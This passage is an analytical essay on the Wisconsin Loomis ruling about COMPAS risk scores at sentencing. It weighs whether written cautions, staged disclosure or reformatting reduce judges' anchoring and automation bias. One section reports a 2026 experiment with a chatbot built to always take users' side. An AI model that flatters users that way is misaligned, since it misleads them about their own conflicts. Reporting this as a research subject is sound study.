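The Supreme Court took the printed warning as evidence that the judge knew about the score's limitations. It is also evidence that a judge can have such a warning in front of him and still cite the score when choosing prison. One case can't show how often that happens, or whether this judge would have decided differently without the score. But it was reason to doubt that repeating the same warning in future reports would be enough.

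### What a judge could do with the cautions

The advisement must list the limitations and also inform the judge of five cautions about COMPAS:

- Northpointe's claim to a trade secret has prevented disclosure of how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
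- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Agencies must constantly monitor such tools and update their comparison groups as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required these cautions partly to keep judges from giving a score too much weight. It reasoned that the cautions would help judges assess how accurate a score is and how much weight it deserves.

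To decide how much weight to give a score, a judge needs to know roughly how large its errors are compared with her own. None of the cautions provides this information or indicates whether scores tend to be too high or too low, or how to correct them. The court declined to evaluate the research, but it expected trial judges to take it into account after reading a sentence or two about it.

The secrecy of the COMPAS formula is a reason to distrust its scores, but it doesn't show how inaccurate they are. Anyone can add up the points on Virginia's checklist for nonviolent offenders, yet it ranked people less accurately than COMPAS did in New York. A warning about secrecy therefore gives a judge no basis for deciding whether to ignore the score, discount it a little or use it as before. A reminder to go through the listed answers with the defendant would be more useful, because they could find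 and correct errors such as a wrong number of arrests.

The caution about group data applies to every statistical forecast, and largely to a judge's own forecasts, which depend on what she has learned from earlier defendants. The caution may stop her from treating "high risk" as a fact about the defendant, but the reoffending rate of similar people can still be a sensible starting point.

The opinion contains a more useful warning, which the court left out of the advisement. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who knew this could check the file for violence before she relied on the score. She would also know that her likely mistake would be to assume from the score that the offender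 had been violent.

The caution about race is the hardest to apply. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Even if it is correct, it doesn't establish that a score of 8 overstates a black defendant's risk.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that 60% of people rated high reoffend and 20% of people rated low do, whichever group they belong to:

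| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high | 60 | 30 |
| People rated low | 40 | 70 |
| People who do not reoffend | 56 | 68 |
| Of these, rated high | 24 (43%) | 12 (18%) |

Among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to have a high rating, although a high rating means the same 60% risk in both groups. If COMPAS worked like this, lowering black defendants' scores would make them less accurate as forecasts, but it would make them more accurate if an 8 meant a lower risk for black defendants than for others. A judge can't tell from the advisement which is the case.

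Adjusting for race would also raise a legal problem. In *Brief in Opposition*, their response to Loomis's petition to the US Supreme Court, Wisconsin's attorney general, Schimel, and solicitor general, Tseytlin, cite a ruling that a judge may not treat race as an aggravating factor. A judge who adjusted scores for race would risk breaking that rule. The caution therefore identifies a possible injustice without giving judges a clear way to avoid it.

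The caution about the tool's purpose is the most practical, because a judge can follow it by using the score to choose the conditions of supervision and setting it aside when she chooses the length of a prison term. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections gave similar advice in its training slides, *COMPAS*. They list things the tool is not, including a "Perfect predictor" and an "In/Out Decision Tool", meaning one for deciding whether someone goes to prison. But the court's caution doesn't help her judge how large the score's errors are when she uses it for a suitable decision.

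All five cautions concern COMPAS or its development. None covers the biases of the person reading the score, such as anchoring or automation bias, or the possibility that a number may affect a judge who has decided to disregard it. This is a serious omission if the cautions are meant to prevent undue weight. In experiments by Rachlinski and his colleagues, American judges moved towards figures that the law required them to ignore, so knowing that a number deserves little weight may not be enough to stop it influencing a judge.

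### A caution that was already out of date

The court required every presentence report to state that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample. This was true of Loomis's assessment but already outdated for new ones when the court ruled. Six months earlier, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' memo *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016) had announced that all adult assessments from 25 January 2016 would use Wisconsin comparison groups.

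The main new group contained 76,776 assessments, 60,817 of men and 15,959 of women, and COMPAS would compare men only with men and women only with women. The change did not apply to earlier assessments. A judge who read the court's wording beside a score calculated in August 2016 would have read that the defendant's comparison group was national, although it came from Wisconsin.

The memo also lists the states in the old national groups as New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's data, lists Ohio and Georgia in place of Virginia and Massachusetts. The two documents may cover different versions of the assessment, but the difference makes it easier to see why the defence expert complained that the court did not know where the comparison group came from.

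Unlike the caution, the draft also gives the direction in which scores differed from national ones. It compared 17,593 assessments of people supervised in the community, and 3,546 of prisoners, with a national group assessed in 2004 and 2005. People supervised in the community scored lower than the national group, and prisoners scored higher. The national group mixed people from probation, parole, jails and prisons, so a group drawn from only one of these would naturally differ from it.

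The choice of comparison group could therefore raise or lower a defendant's score. Someone who scores 6 against the mixed national group would tend to score higher against Wisconsin's probationers, who are mostly lower-risk, and lower against its prisoners. A defendant awaiting sentence doesn't clearly belong in either group, since the judge has yet to decide which one he will join. The draft gives no figures for the size of the shifts, and some of its counts are inconsistent (it lists more men under community supervision than people in total). In a later memo, the department expected only slight changes in the distribution of scores.

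Changing the comparison group, which the department calls norming, affects only how the tool converts a defendant's raw sum into a rank. Validation is a separate step that means following people after their assessment to find out whether those with higher scores reoffend more. Converting the same sums into new deciles leaves people of the same sex in the same order, apart from more or fewer ties. If the formula ranked Wisconsin's men badly before January 2016, it would therefore have ranked them about as badly afterwards, despite the memo's claim that Wisconsin groups would increase the tool's validity.

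The strongest sign of testing since then is a University of Chicago thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024). Using data from the Wisconsin corrections department, Loudermilk Bhatia concluded that COMPAS validly identifies the risk of reoffending "on a general level", but still called for rigorous external validation studies. The thesis therefore does little to settle whether the state's caution should be dropped. Loudermilk Bhatia also found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to the length of sentences. That result would appear if judges obeyed the ban on using scores to set severity, but also if they let a score add a few months to sentences that depended mostly on the offence.

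The court wrote that the advisement should be updated regularly and that a Wisconsin validation study would require removing the caution or explaining the results, but it did not make anyone responsible for the updates. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections website still describes COMPAS as the department's tool for assessing risk and needs and planning each offender's case. The description does not mention a validation study or the cautions, so it does not show whether the advisement has changed since 2016.

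Wisconsin's earlier record gives little reason to assume that it tests its risk tools regularly. According to the CSG Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*, when the department hired the centre to test its previous risk tool, the tool had not been validated since 1984. Other agencies test more often. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* re-examined the tool in a New Mexico jail a few years after a 2020 study, because pretrial detention policies and the mix of people in the jail had changed. It tested predictions of misconduct in jail, so its results are of little use to a sentencing judge, but it shows that a single county can arrange the monitoring the Wisconsin court considered necessary.

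### Indiana's approach and other rules

The Indiana Supreme Court had considered similar questions six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), and did not require a written warning. The defendant, a 20-year-old, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. His LSI-R score of 41 put him in the high-risk category, and the trial judge mentioned the result twice during the hearing. The judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

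The court upheld the sentence and encouraged judges to use such tools. It held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and should not determine the total length of a sentence. A judge may use the score to decide how the offender serves the sentence, including how much of it to suspend. The *Loomis* opinion quotes this rule with approval.

The distinction protects a defendant less than it seems to, because a high score can add to someone's time in prison without changing the total sentence, which is what the rule protects. If Malenchik's score had persuaded the judge not to suspend any of his sentence, the total would still have been six years, but he would have faced two more years in custody.

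Indiana's rule also applies to low scores. In the companion case *J.S. v. State* (2010), as reported by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial judge had not treated his relatively low LSI-R score as a reason for leniency. The court answered by citing its holding in *Malenchik*. A defendant with a low score can still use it to ask for a suspended sentence. Indiana's Court of Appeals has continued to cite these rulings, and a nonbinding 2023 decision is listed among those citing the Indiana Supreme Court's *J.S. v. State* (2010).

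Indiana differs from Wisconsin mainly in how much it trusts its judges. The court left the weight of a score to their discretion, citing the presumption that a judge knows the law and considers only proper evidence. Courts may need that presumption to function, but it conflicts with what the anchoring experiments found about how people respond to numbers. The court quoted a warning from the LSI-R's manual that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty", but it did not require probation officers to print the warning beside the score.

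When Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court, Schimel and Tseytlin knew of only two detailed decisions on the issue by state supreme courts or federal appeals courts, *Malenchik* and *Loomis*, and argued that the justices should wait for more. The justices declined to hear the case. In West Virginia, a concurring opinion in *State v. Rogers* (2015) left the use of risk tools to each judge's discretion. Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider risk assessment results at sentencing.

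The European Union's AI Act (2024) addresses how people respond to a tool as well as the tool's weaknesses. Article 14 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of possible automation bias. A points formula like Virginia's might not count as AI under the Act. The article also leaves open how to make people aware of the bias and whether awareness would reduce it.

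## Whether warnings reduce the influence of a score

When the Wisconsin Supreme Court required the advisement, it cited no test of whether written warnings change how officials use a score. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds "scant evidence" for the court's decision to allow COMPAS as long as a judge oversees its use. Researchers have since tested Loomis-style warnings on members of the public, and others have tested similar warnings on people receiving advice from AI systems. Psychologists had already studied for years whether people can resist a number after someone warns them about it.

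### From reading a warning to correcting a sentence

A judge has to read a warning for it to work. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated information, cites research showing that a warning's placement, format and signal words affect whether people notice it. People may also notice a warning but discount it because the message around it seems useful or authoritative. Both problems could arise in Wisconsin, where judges see the same warning paragraphs in report after report, next to a chart that a state agency chose to include.

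A judge who reads and believes the warning still has to correct for the score's influence on her decision. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that people can remove an unwanted influence only if they know it is there, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and can control their judgment enough to adjust it.

People often fail to notice an anchor's influence on them. Most of the junior lawyers in the dice experiment, for example, thought the number was irrelevant to their decision. Research by Green and Chen also suggests that people underestimate how much an algorithm's advice affects them.

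The size of the influence is even harder to judge. Suppose a judge would have imposed 48 months without a score, but a high score has moved her to 54. If she tries to undo the effect, her final sentence depends on what she thinks the effect was:

| What the judge believes the score did | Her correction | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 54 months |
| Added 3 months | 3 months less | 51 months |
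| Added 6 months | 6 months less | 48 months |
| Added 12 months | 12 months less | 42 months |
| Took off 3 months | 3 months more | 57 months |

To correct for a score's influence, a judge who has been warned about it must estimate how much it changed her sentence. Suppose she would have given 48 months without the score, and seeing it raised her sentence to 54. She returns to 48 only if she believes the score added six months. If she believes it added a year, she overcorrects to 42. She could also correct for an influence that never occurred, in which case a defendant with a high score would get a shorter sentence than he would have received with no score.

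Even a judge who knows the right correction may not make it. If she expects the public to blame her for a lenient sentence, she has little reason to shorten it. And if anchoring works by selective recall, the score brings the defendant's old assaults to mind, and these may still affect the conditions she sets for supervision even after she subtracts six months from the sentence.

The right amount of influence also differs between decisions. Under *Loomis*, a score should have no effect on the severity of a sentence, but a judge may use it when setting the conditions of supervision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* points out that risk assessments can't improve outcomes in the way the court hoped unless they influence decisions. A warning that simply made judges distrust COMPAS might therefore improve their decisions about sentence length but worsen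 those about supervision.

### Forewarning people about anchors

Wilson and colleagues (1996) published five experiments on how an irrelevant number affects a later estimate. In one, they warned some participants beforehand that a number already in their heads could influence their answers, and asked them not to let it. The participants' estimates still moved towards the number. Offering a prize for accurate answers did not remove the effect either.

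This warning covered more than the Loomis advisement does, because it named the bias and included a request to guard against it. But participants weren't told how far off their answers were likely to be, and they had no way to work that out.

In two experiments, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2005) found that warnings and payments for accuracy led people to adjust further from self-generated anchors, but had no detectable effect when the experimenter supplied the anchor. A self-generated anchor is a starting point that people come up with themselves. For example, many Americans trying to remember the year George Washington became president start from 1776, the year of independence, and move forward because they know he took office later.

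Epley and Gilovich concluded that people deliberately adjust from a number they thought of themselves and know is wrong, so they can adjust further if they try harder. A number from someone else influences people mainly by leading them to recall facts that fit it, and extra effort doesn't undo that. A risk score comes from someone else, so on this theory a warning should do little to reduce its influence.

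Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010) offered a different explanation. They found that paying people for accuracy also made them move further from an anchor supplied by the experimenter, provided they were sure whether the true answer was higher or lower. People who were unsure did not know which way to adjust, even if they tried harder. If the same applies to sentencing, a warning would have to give the likely direction of the error, and most of the Loomis cautions don't.

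These experiments mostly concern numbers that people had no good reason to use. A judge uses a risk score at least partly because she thinks it is informative. A convincing reason to distrust the score could reduce the influence that comes from this belief, even if she can't control the rest. So the fact that forewarning failed in the laboratory doesn't settle whether the advisement works.

### Judges who must disregard what they know

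The ban on using a score to decide the severity of a sentence resembles an instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence, because in both cases the judge sees the information but may not use it. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how well judges ignore such information in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), which reports experiments with 265 judges. Each judge read hypothetical cases, and some versions included information that the law excluded.

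In one case about damages, some judges learned how much the plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks, which they were not allowed to consider when setting the award. The demand was $175,000 in one version and $10 million in another. Awards moved towards the demand, and Bystranowski and colleagues calculated effects of 0.58 and 0.86 for these two comparisons. The judges knew the rule, so an overlooked or misunderstood warning is unlikely to explain the result.

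A sentencing case in the same study is more like *Loomis*. Judges gave longer sentences when they knew facts that the government had promised not to use against the defendant at sentencing. Privileged lawyer-client material and an alleged rape victim's sexual history also affected their decisions.

Judges succeeded in two other tests. They disregarded a confession that the police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when they decided whether the police had sufficient grounds to conduct it. Judges can therefore set some information aside, but not reliably.

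The facts in these cases were relevant, though inadmissible, so some judges may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to ignore them. The same could happen with a risk score. A judge who believes a defendant is dangerous may find it hard to accept that this should not affect the length of the prison sentence.

Whether people disregard information seems to depend on the reason for excluding it. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors largely disregarded a recording when they learned that it was barely audible, but not when they learned the police had made it illegally. If judges respond similarly, they will find the Loomis limitations harder to obey than the cautions, because the limitations forbid certain uses of a score without giving any reason to doubt it.

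### A disclaimer about race

Vaccaro and Waldo ran the first direct test of a Loomis caution, in the same project as their experiment with altered scores. They divided 225 people recruited through Mechanical Turk into three groups of 75, and everyone judged the same 40 defendants from Broward County. The first group saw only the defendants' profiles, the second also saw their genuine COMPAS scores, and the third saw both, with a one-sentence disclaimer beneath each score that closely followed the court's caution about race.

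| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and disclaimer | 53.5% |

In Vaccaro and Waldo's study, neither the score nor the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. When asked how they had used the scores, none of the participants mentioned the disclaimer.

The estimate of the disclaimer's effect is imprecise. The published p-value of 0.149 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1 percentage point in accuracy to a gain of about 6. COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65% of these defendants, 14 points better than those of people who saw its scores without a disclaimer. The result is therefore compatible with the disclaimer having closed two-fifths of that gap.

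A larger problem is that accuracy is a poor measure of influence. Suppose a participant follows the score in ten doubtful cases and gets five of them right. After reading a disclaimer, she ignores the score in all ten and gets the other five right. Her accuracy is the same, although the disclaimer has removed the score's influence.

Leaving out the score had no detectable effect on accuracy in this experiment, so a disclaimer that made everyone ignore the score probably would not have had one either. On average, the group that saw the disclaimer recovered 2.5 of the 3.2 points that separated the group shown only the score from the group shown no score. A successful disclaimer might produce that pattern, but chance could easily explain both differences.

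Participants also rated each defendant's risk themselves. Vaccaro and Waldo could have tested the disclaimer more directly by checking whether it made these ratings follow the displayed scores less closely, but their published results for this experiment cover only accuracy. An average over all 40 defendants might also hide an effect limited to black defendants, who were the obvious subject of the disclaimer.

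The second experiment found anchoring by altering the scores, but none of its participants saw a disclaimer. Vaccaro and Waldo therefore did not test whether a warning weakens anchoring. That would require four groups, in which people see either a raised or a lowered score, with or without a warning. If the warning works, the gap between ratings for raised and lowered scores should be smaller among people who read it.

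### The court's warnings and decisions about bail

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, ran a much broader test. Their 878 participants were Americans who had served on juries, and the fifty cases were real ones in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises what happened in each version:

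| Version of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| The warnings required in *Loomis* | Changed estimates of risk and confidence, but not decisions to grant bail |
| The same warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the low accuracy of machine predictions | Essentially the same |
| No first decision before seeing the prediction | Warnings did not affect bail decisions |
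| More cases involving violent crime | No change in the results |
| Feedback and payment for correct answers | A small effect, short of the usual standard of significance |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphic warnings | Participants followed the advice less, particularly when it was closer to the truth |

The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, so participants had not simply skipped them. But the warnings did not make participants better at identifying who would reoffend. A lower or less confident estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because a warning could lower someone's estimate for every defendant, including those whose risk had been predicted accurately.

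The plain-language version weakens the argument that the advisement fails only because lawyers wrote it. Accuracy information was the most obvious omission from the court's cautions, but adding it made little difference. Participants who received both still had no way to tell which of the fifty predictions were wrong.

Bail decisions may have stayed the same because they are yes-or-no choices, which a small change in an estimate rarely reverses. The same warnings might alter prison terms by a few months, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača did not test this.

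The influence of machine advice on such decisions also seems to be small, so a warning could not reduce it by much. In the earlier yes-or-no experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants' answers moved towards the program's by a net 5.6 percentage points. A warning that halved this movement would have changed about one and a half of each person's 50 answers.

A study's ability to detect such a change depends on how many people it tests and how much they differ. As a rough illustration, suppose the advice moved bail decisions by the same 5.6 points, each group contained 110 people, and the share of decisions that matched the advice had a standard deviation of 8 points between people. The margin of error for comparing two groups would then be about 2 points. Finding no difference would rule out a warning that halved the influence of the advice, but not one that reduced it by a third.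 The null results therefore give good reason to doubt that the warnings have a large effect on bail decisions, though a smaller effect remains possible.

The graphic warnings reduced reliance more when the advice was closer to the truth, so they did more harm than a warning that made people reject advice at random would have. Even random rejection would have made people's answers less accurate. In the yes-or-no experiment, the program was right about 68% of defendants and participants' first answers were right about 60%, and they disagreed in 28% of cases. These figures imply that the program was right in about 64% of the disagreements. For every 100 disagreements in which such a warning led people to reject the program's answer, they would avoid about 36 mistakes and make 64 new ones.

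This treatment would also be hard to reproduce in court, because it combined the warnings with feedback and payment. A sentencing judge does not find out within minutes whether the defendant will reoffend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticise another experiment on forecasts of reoffending for giving participants immediate feedback. With seven versions to compare, a significant result could also occur by chance, though this one came from the strongest treatment, where an effect was most likely.

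### Warnings on advice from AI systems

Recent experiments on AI advice are further from sentencing, but they are larger or measure reliance more directly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to the second that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

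The two explicit labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and rate it as less objective, with effects (d) between 0.11 and 0.18. The researchers then measured how strongly participants believed they had been in the right, which a successful label would lower, and how willing they were to repair the conflict, which it would raise.

| Label | Belief of being right, d (95% interval) | Willingness to repair, d (95% interval) |
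|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It may agree when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, with a statement of the harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed participants' opinions of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, but their intervals make this conclusion less certain. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The effects of the first and last labels on willingness to repair were clearly smaller than that, but the two explicit labels could have had effects of up to 0.19 or 0.20 on participants' belief that they were right. The estimated effects on this belief were also only slightly smaller than the effects on trust, so the difference between the labels' effects on opinions of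 the chatbot and on its influence may be partly due to chance.

Still, the experiment sets a useful standard. No one has tested the Loomis warnings in a study that specified in advance how large an effect would matter and included enough people to rule out an effect of that size.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest why labels might fail. People tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them, so readers may think a general warning does not apply to them. A label can also make people overestimate how well they understand a system, which may lead them to rely on it more. Judges could react to the advisement in the same way, especially if they think having read it protects them.

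Some warnings reduce reliance on bad advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to sort pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled one type. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong. In the second and third, some read a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the mislabelled samples while participants could see the system's advice.

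| Experiment | Participants | Warned | Not warned | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 | 198 | 17% | About 30% | Not tested |
| 3 | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings did not make people reject correct advice, so here they improved decisions rather than just making people more distrustful. The general warning helped in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, which used the same wording. These results are compatible because the third experiment's estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points. In the two experiments combined, warned participants gave wrong answers about 24% of the time, compared with about 32% for unwarned participants.

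In the third experiment, even warned participants made eight times as many of these errors as people who had no AI advice. Once everyone worked without advice, the warned group's error rate fell to 15%, compared with 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never received advice. Vicente and Matute interpret this as a sign that the warning protected participants from learning the system's bias, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

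The first experiment also included a group who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group made errors 20% of the time, a rate that fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Vicente and Matute advise stating how often the recommendations are wrong, but their evidence that this works better than stating how often they are correct is weak.

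People who received no information about accuracy followed the system's bad advice, although they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Knowing roughly how often a tool fails was therefore not enough to make people reject its mistakes, even though they could see each mistake by looking at the picture. A judge cannot check a risk score this way, because nothing in the file reveals whether the defendant will reoffend, so the experiment probably overstates how much a similar warning in a presentence report could help.

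Warnings seem to help less where errors are harder to spot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice while answering law-school admission questions and estimating quantities from pictures. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task. But the measures generally did not help people distinguish good advice from bad, and in some conditions participants became more confident after making bad decisions.

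A warning about bias, in particular, risks overcorrection. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. The Loomis caution about race could have the same effect if COMPAS forecasts are as accurate for the racial group concerned as for others.

### Tests with judges

Neither test of the Loomis warnings involved judges or had participants set a sentence. No published experiment appears to have compared the sentences sitting judges choose with and without the full advisement.

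The closest evidence concerns explanations rather than warnings, and it comes from only eight judges. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision? (2022)* describes how they responded to a pretrial risk score shown with statements of how the score would change if a fact about the defendant were different. Some judges found these statements confusing at first. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they largely ignored the statements, and further training did not change their decisions. The judges had already used the tool without explanations, so habit may have contributed.

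One of the eight said that judges had been asked to defer to the tool. A warning that a score deserves little weight would contradict such a request, and a judge might reasonably give more attention to the people who run her court than to a standard written warning.

Judges could also respond to the advisement better than the public does. They have practice applying legal limits on evidence, and a defence lawyer can use the cautions to argue that a score deserves less weight. If the lawyer points out that the defendant's high violence score reflects his youth and unemployment, the judge learns which way to adjust for the score and why. Experiments in which people read a warning alone at a computer don't measure this possible benefit.

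Researchers could feasibly test the advisement on judges with hypothetical cases and the four-group design that Vaccaro and Waldo did not use. Suppose that sentences are 0.62 standard deviations longer with a high score than with a low one, which is the corrected average difference between high and low anchors in legal experiments. With 340 judges, the number in the experiment by Skeem and colleagues, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a warning that removed this difference. They would need about 1,300 judges to have the same chance of detecting a warning that halved it, or fewer if each judge decided several cases. Both experiments would need more judges if risk scores have less influence than anchors in months or dollars. But the smaller experiment could still test whether the advisement meets the requirement in *Loomis* that a score have no influence on the severity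 of a sentence.

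## Changing when and how the score is shown

A warning leaves the score in front of the judge and relies on her to resist it. Courts could instead change when she sees the score, what she has to write about it, what it looks like, or whether she sees it at all. Most tests of these changes used members of the public, who predicted rearrest rather than choosing a sentence. Evidence from judges exists for only two of the changes, explaining how a score would change and removing the score completely. The evidence on removal comes from the Dane County trial and the experiment with 340 judges, which both included cases without a score.

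Ideally, a remedy would reduce a score's influence most when the score is wrong. One that reduces every score's influence equally also makes people rely less on accurate forecasts. The graphic warnings were even worse, because they reduced reliance most when the advice was good.

### Recording a sentence before opening the score

A judge could read the presentence report without the risk score, write down a tentative sentence, and then open the score and decide whether to revise. If anchoring works by selective recall, this order should reduce the score's influence, because the judge thinks about the file before any number can affect which facts she remembers. The probation officer's recommendation would also have to stay sealed if the officer had seen the score.

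In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen compared ways of showing a tool's predictions to people on Mechanical Turk. 1,156 participants estimated the chance that defendants would be rearrested or miss court if released before trial, and 732 others estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Some saw the tool's prediction at once, while others made their own estimate first and could then revise it. Estimating first produced the most accurate predictions in both tasks. However, no arrangement led people to rely on the tool more when it was more accurate, so they had apparently not learned to spot its mistakes.

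Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) made a similar comparison in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* and found no such benefit. Their participants assessed people sentenced in Pennsylvania and were nearly equally accurate whether they saw the tool's estimate immediately or after making their own. Participants who made their own estimate first gave final estimates significantly closer to the tool's, the opposite of what anchoring would produce.

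Asking people to reconsider right after showing them a number may suggest that they should move towards it. Participants also spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, so those who saw everything at once may have barely looked at the tool's estimate. A judge who studies a file for an hour might respond differently.

A judge's own first estimate can also become an anchor. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 30%, and the score puts it at 50% and deserves a weight of 0.5. She should move to 40%, but if she adjusts too little from her own number, she might stop at 34%. In an experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people who recorded an estimate and then always saw the tool's prediction gave it an average weight of only 0.32, although the tool was more accurate than people working alone. Epley and Gilovich found that effort helps people adjust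 from numbers they thought of themselves, but their participants knew those numbers were wrong, and a judge has no such reason to doubt her own tentative sentence.

Any protection may also wear off with experience. Noti and Chen found that when people saw the tool's prediction after every estimate, their first estimates began to resemble its predictions. The tool never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its advice almost never did either. People without the tool predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their predictions overall. A judge who has seen thousands of scores may likewise be influenced by them when choosing an initial sentence, before seeing the score for that case.

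The procedure would take a judge little time, and the record would show how much she changed the sentence after seeing the score. But *Loomis* doesn't allow a score to affect the severity of a sentence at all, so she would have to make the length final before opening the score.

### Arguing against the score

Another option is to have the judge write down why the score may be wrong for this defendant. Psychologists call this considering the opposite.

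Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) tested the technique on German car experts. They suggested a high or low value for a used car and asked the experts what the car was worth. Experts who first had to argue against the suggested value were less influenced by it than the others. This fits the theory of selective recall, because arguing against the anchor brought to mind facts that the experts would otherwise have been less likely to recall.

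In a second experiment, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive. This suggests that considering the opposite shifts judgments away from the anchor but leaves the anchor's own effect in place. The two effects may not be equal, so someone with many good counterarguments could overcorrect.

Asking a judge to explain why a score might be wrong gives her a more specific task than a general warning does. If the defendant has a high violence score, for example, she may check whether he has ever been violent. But almost every file contains some reason to doubt a score, so the exercise could also lead her to discount accurate ones. If the score is low, she would have to look for signs that the defendant is dangerous, and might then give a longer sentence to someone the tool had rated correctly.

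No study appears to have tested the "consider the opposite" technique on judges who see risk scores. A useful test would include both genuine and altered scores, to check whether writing down reasons the score might be wrong reduces the influence of the altered scores more than that of the genuine ones.

### Changing what the judge sees

In the New York data, the same forecast could appear as a score of 8 out of 10, as "high", as a 43% chance of a new arrest within two years, or as a 57% chance of no new arrest. Showing a percentage would at least stop a judge from reading the 8 as an 80% risk.

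The wording of a percentage can change decisions. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John (2011) asked people to decide hypothetical cases of involuntary civil commitment, in which a court confines someone for psychiatric treatment. Participants generally chose confinement when told there was a 26% chance of violence, but release when told there was a 74% chance of no violence, which means the same thing. Printing both figures might reduce this effect.

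People shown a percentage must also decide how much risk is too much. Fogliato and colleagues found that people often predicted a rearrest even when they had put its likelihood well below 50%. Their participants moved their percentage estimates substantially towards the tool's but rarely changed a yes-or-no prediction to match it. In the earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants saw a yes-or-no prediction from the program, and Fogliato and colleagues think this is why more of those participants switched to its answer. If so, advice has more influence when it takes the same form as the decision, and replacing a number with a recommendation could increase the tool's influence.

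Showing a range is meant to convey uncertainty, but a conventional margin of error could make the score seem more certain. Lansing's study included 1,694 people who scored 8, so the margin around their 42.6% rearrest rate is only about 2.4 percentage points. A display reading "40% to 45%" would describe how precisely she had measured the group's rate, but a judge might think it described how precisely the tool could predict the defendant's own risk.

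A more informative range might show how much the score depends on choices made in building the tool. For example, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* compared two similarly accurate models, built using slightly different years of data, that scored 19,545 applications to a selective American university from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

The admissions staff saw one of the two scores for each application, picked at random by the researchers, with no range or other statement of uncertainty. Where the models disagreed, the admission rate was about 4.4% when staff saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that chance could explain. The margin of error also allows a rise to about 5%, or a quarter more admissions, so a modest influence remains possible. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores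 widened.

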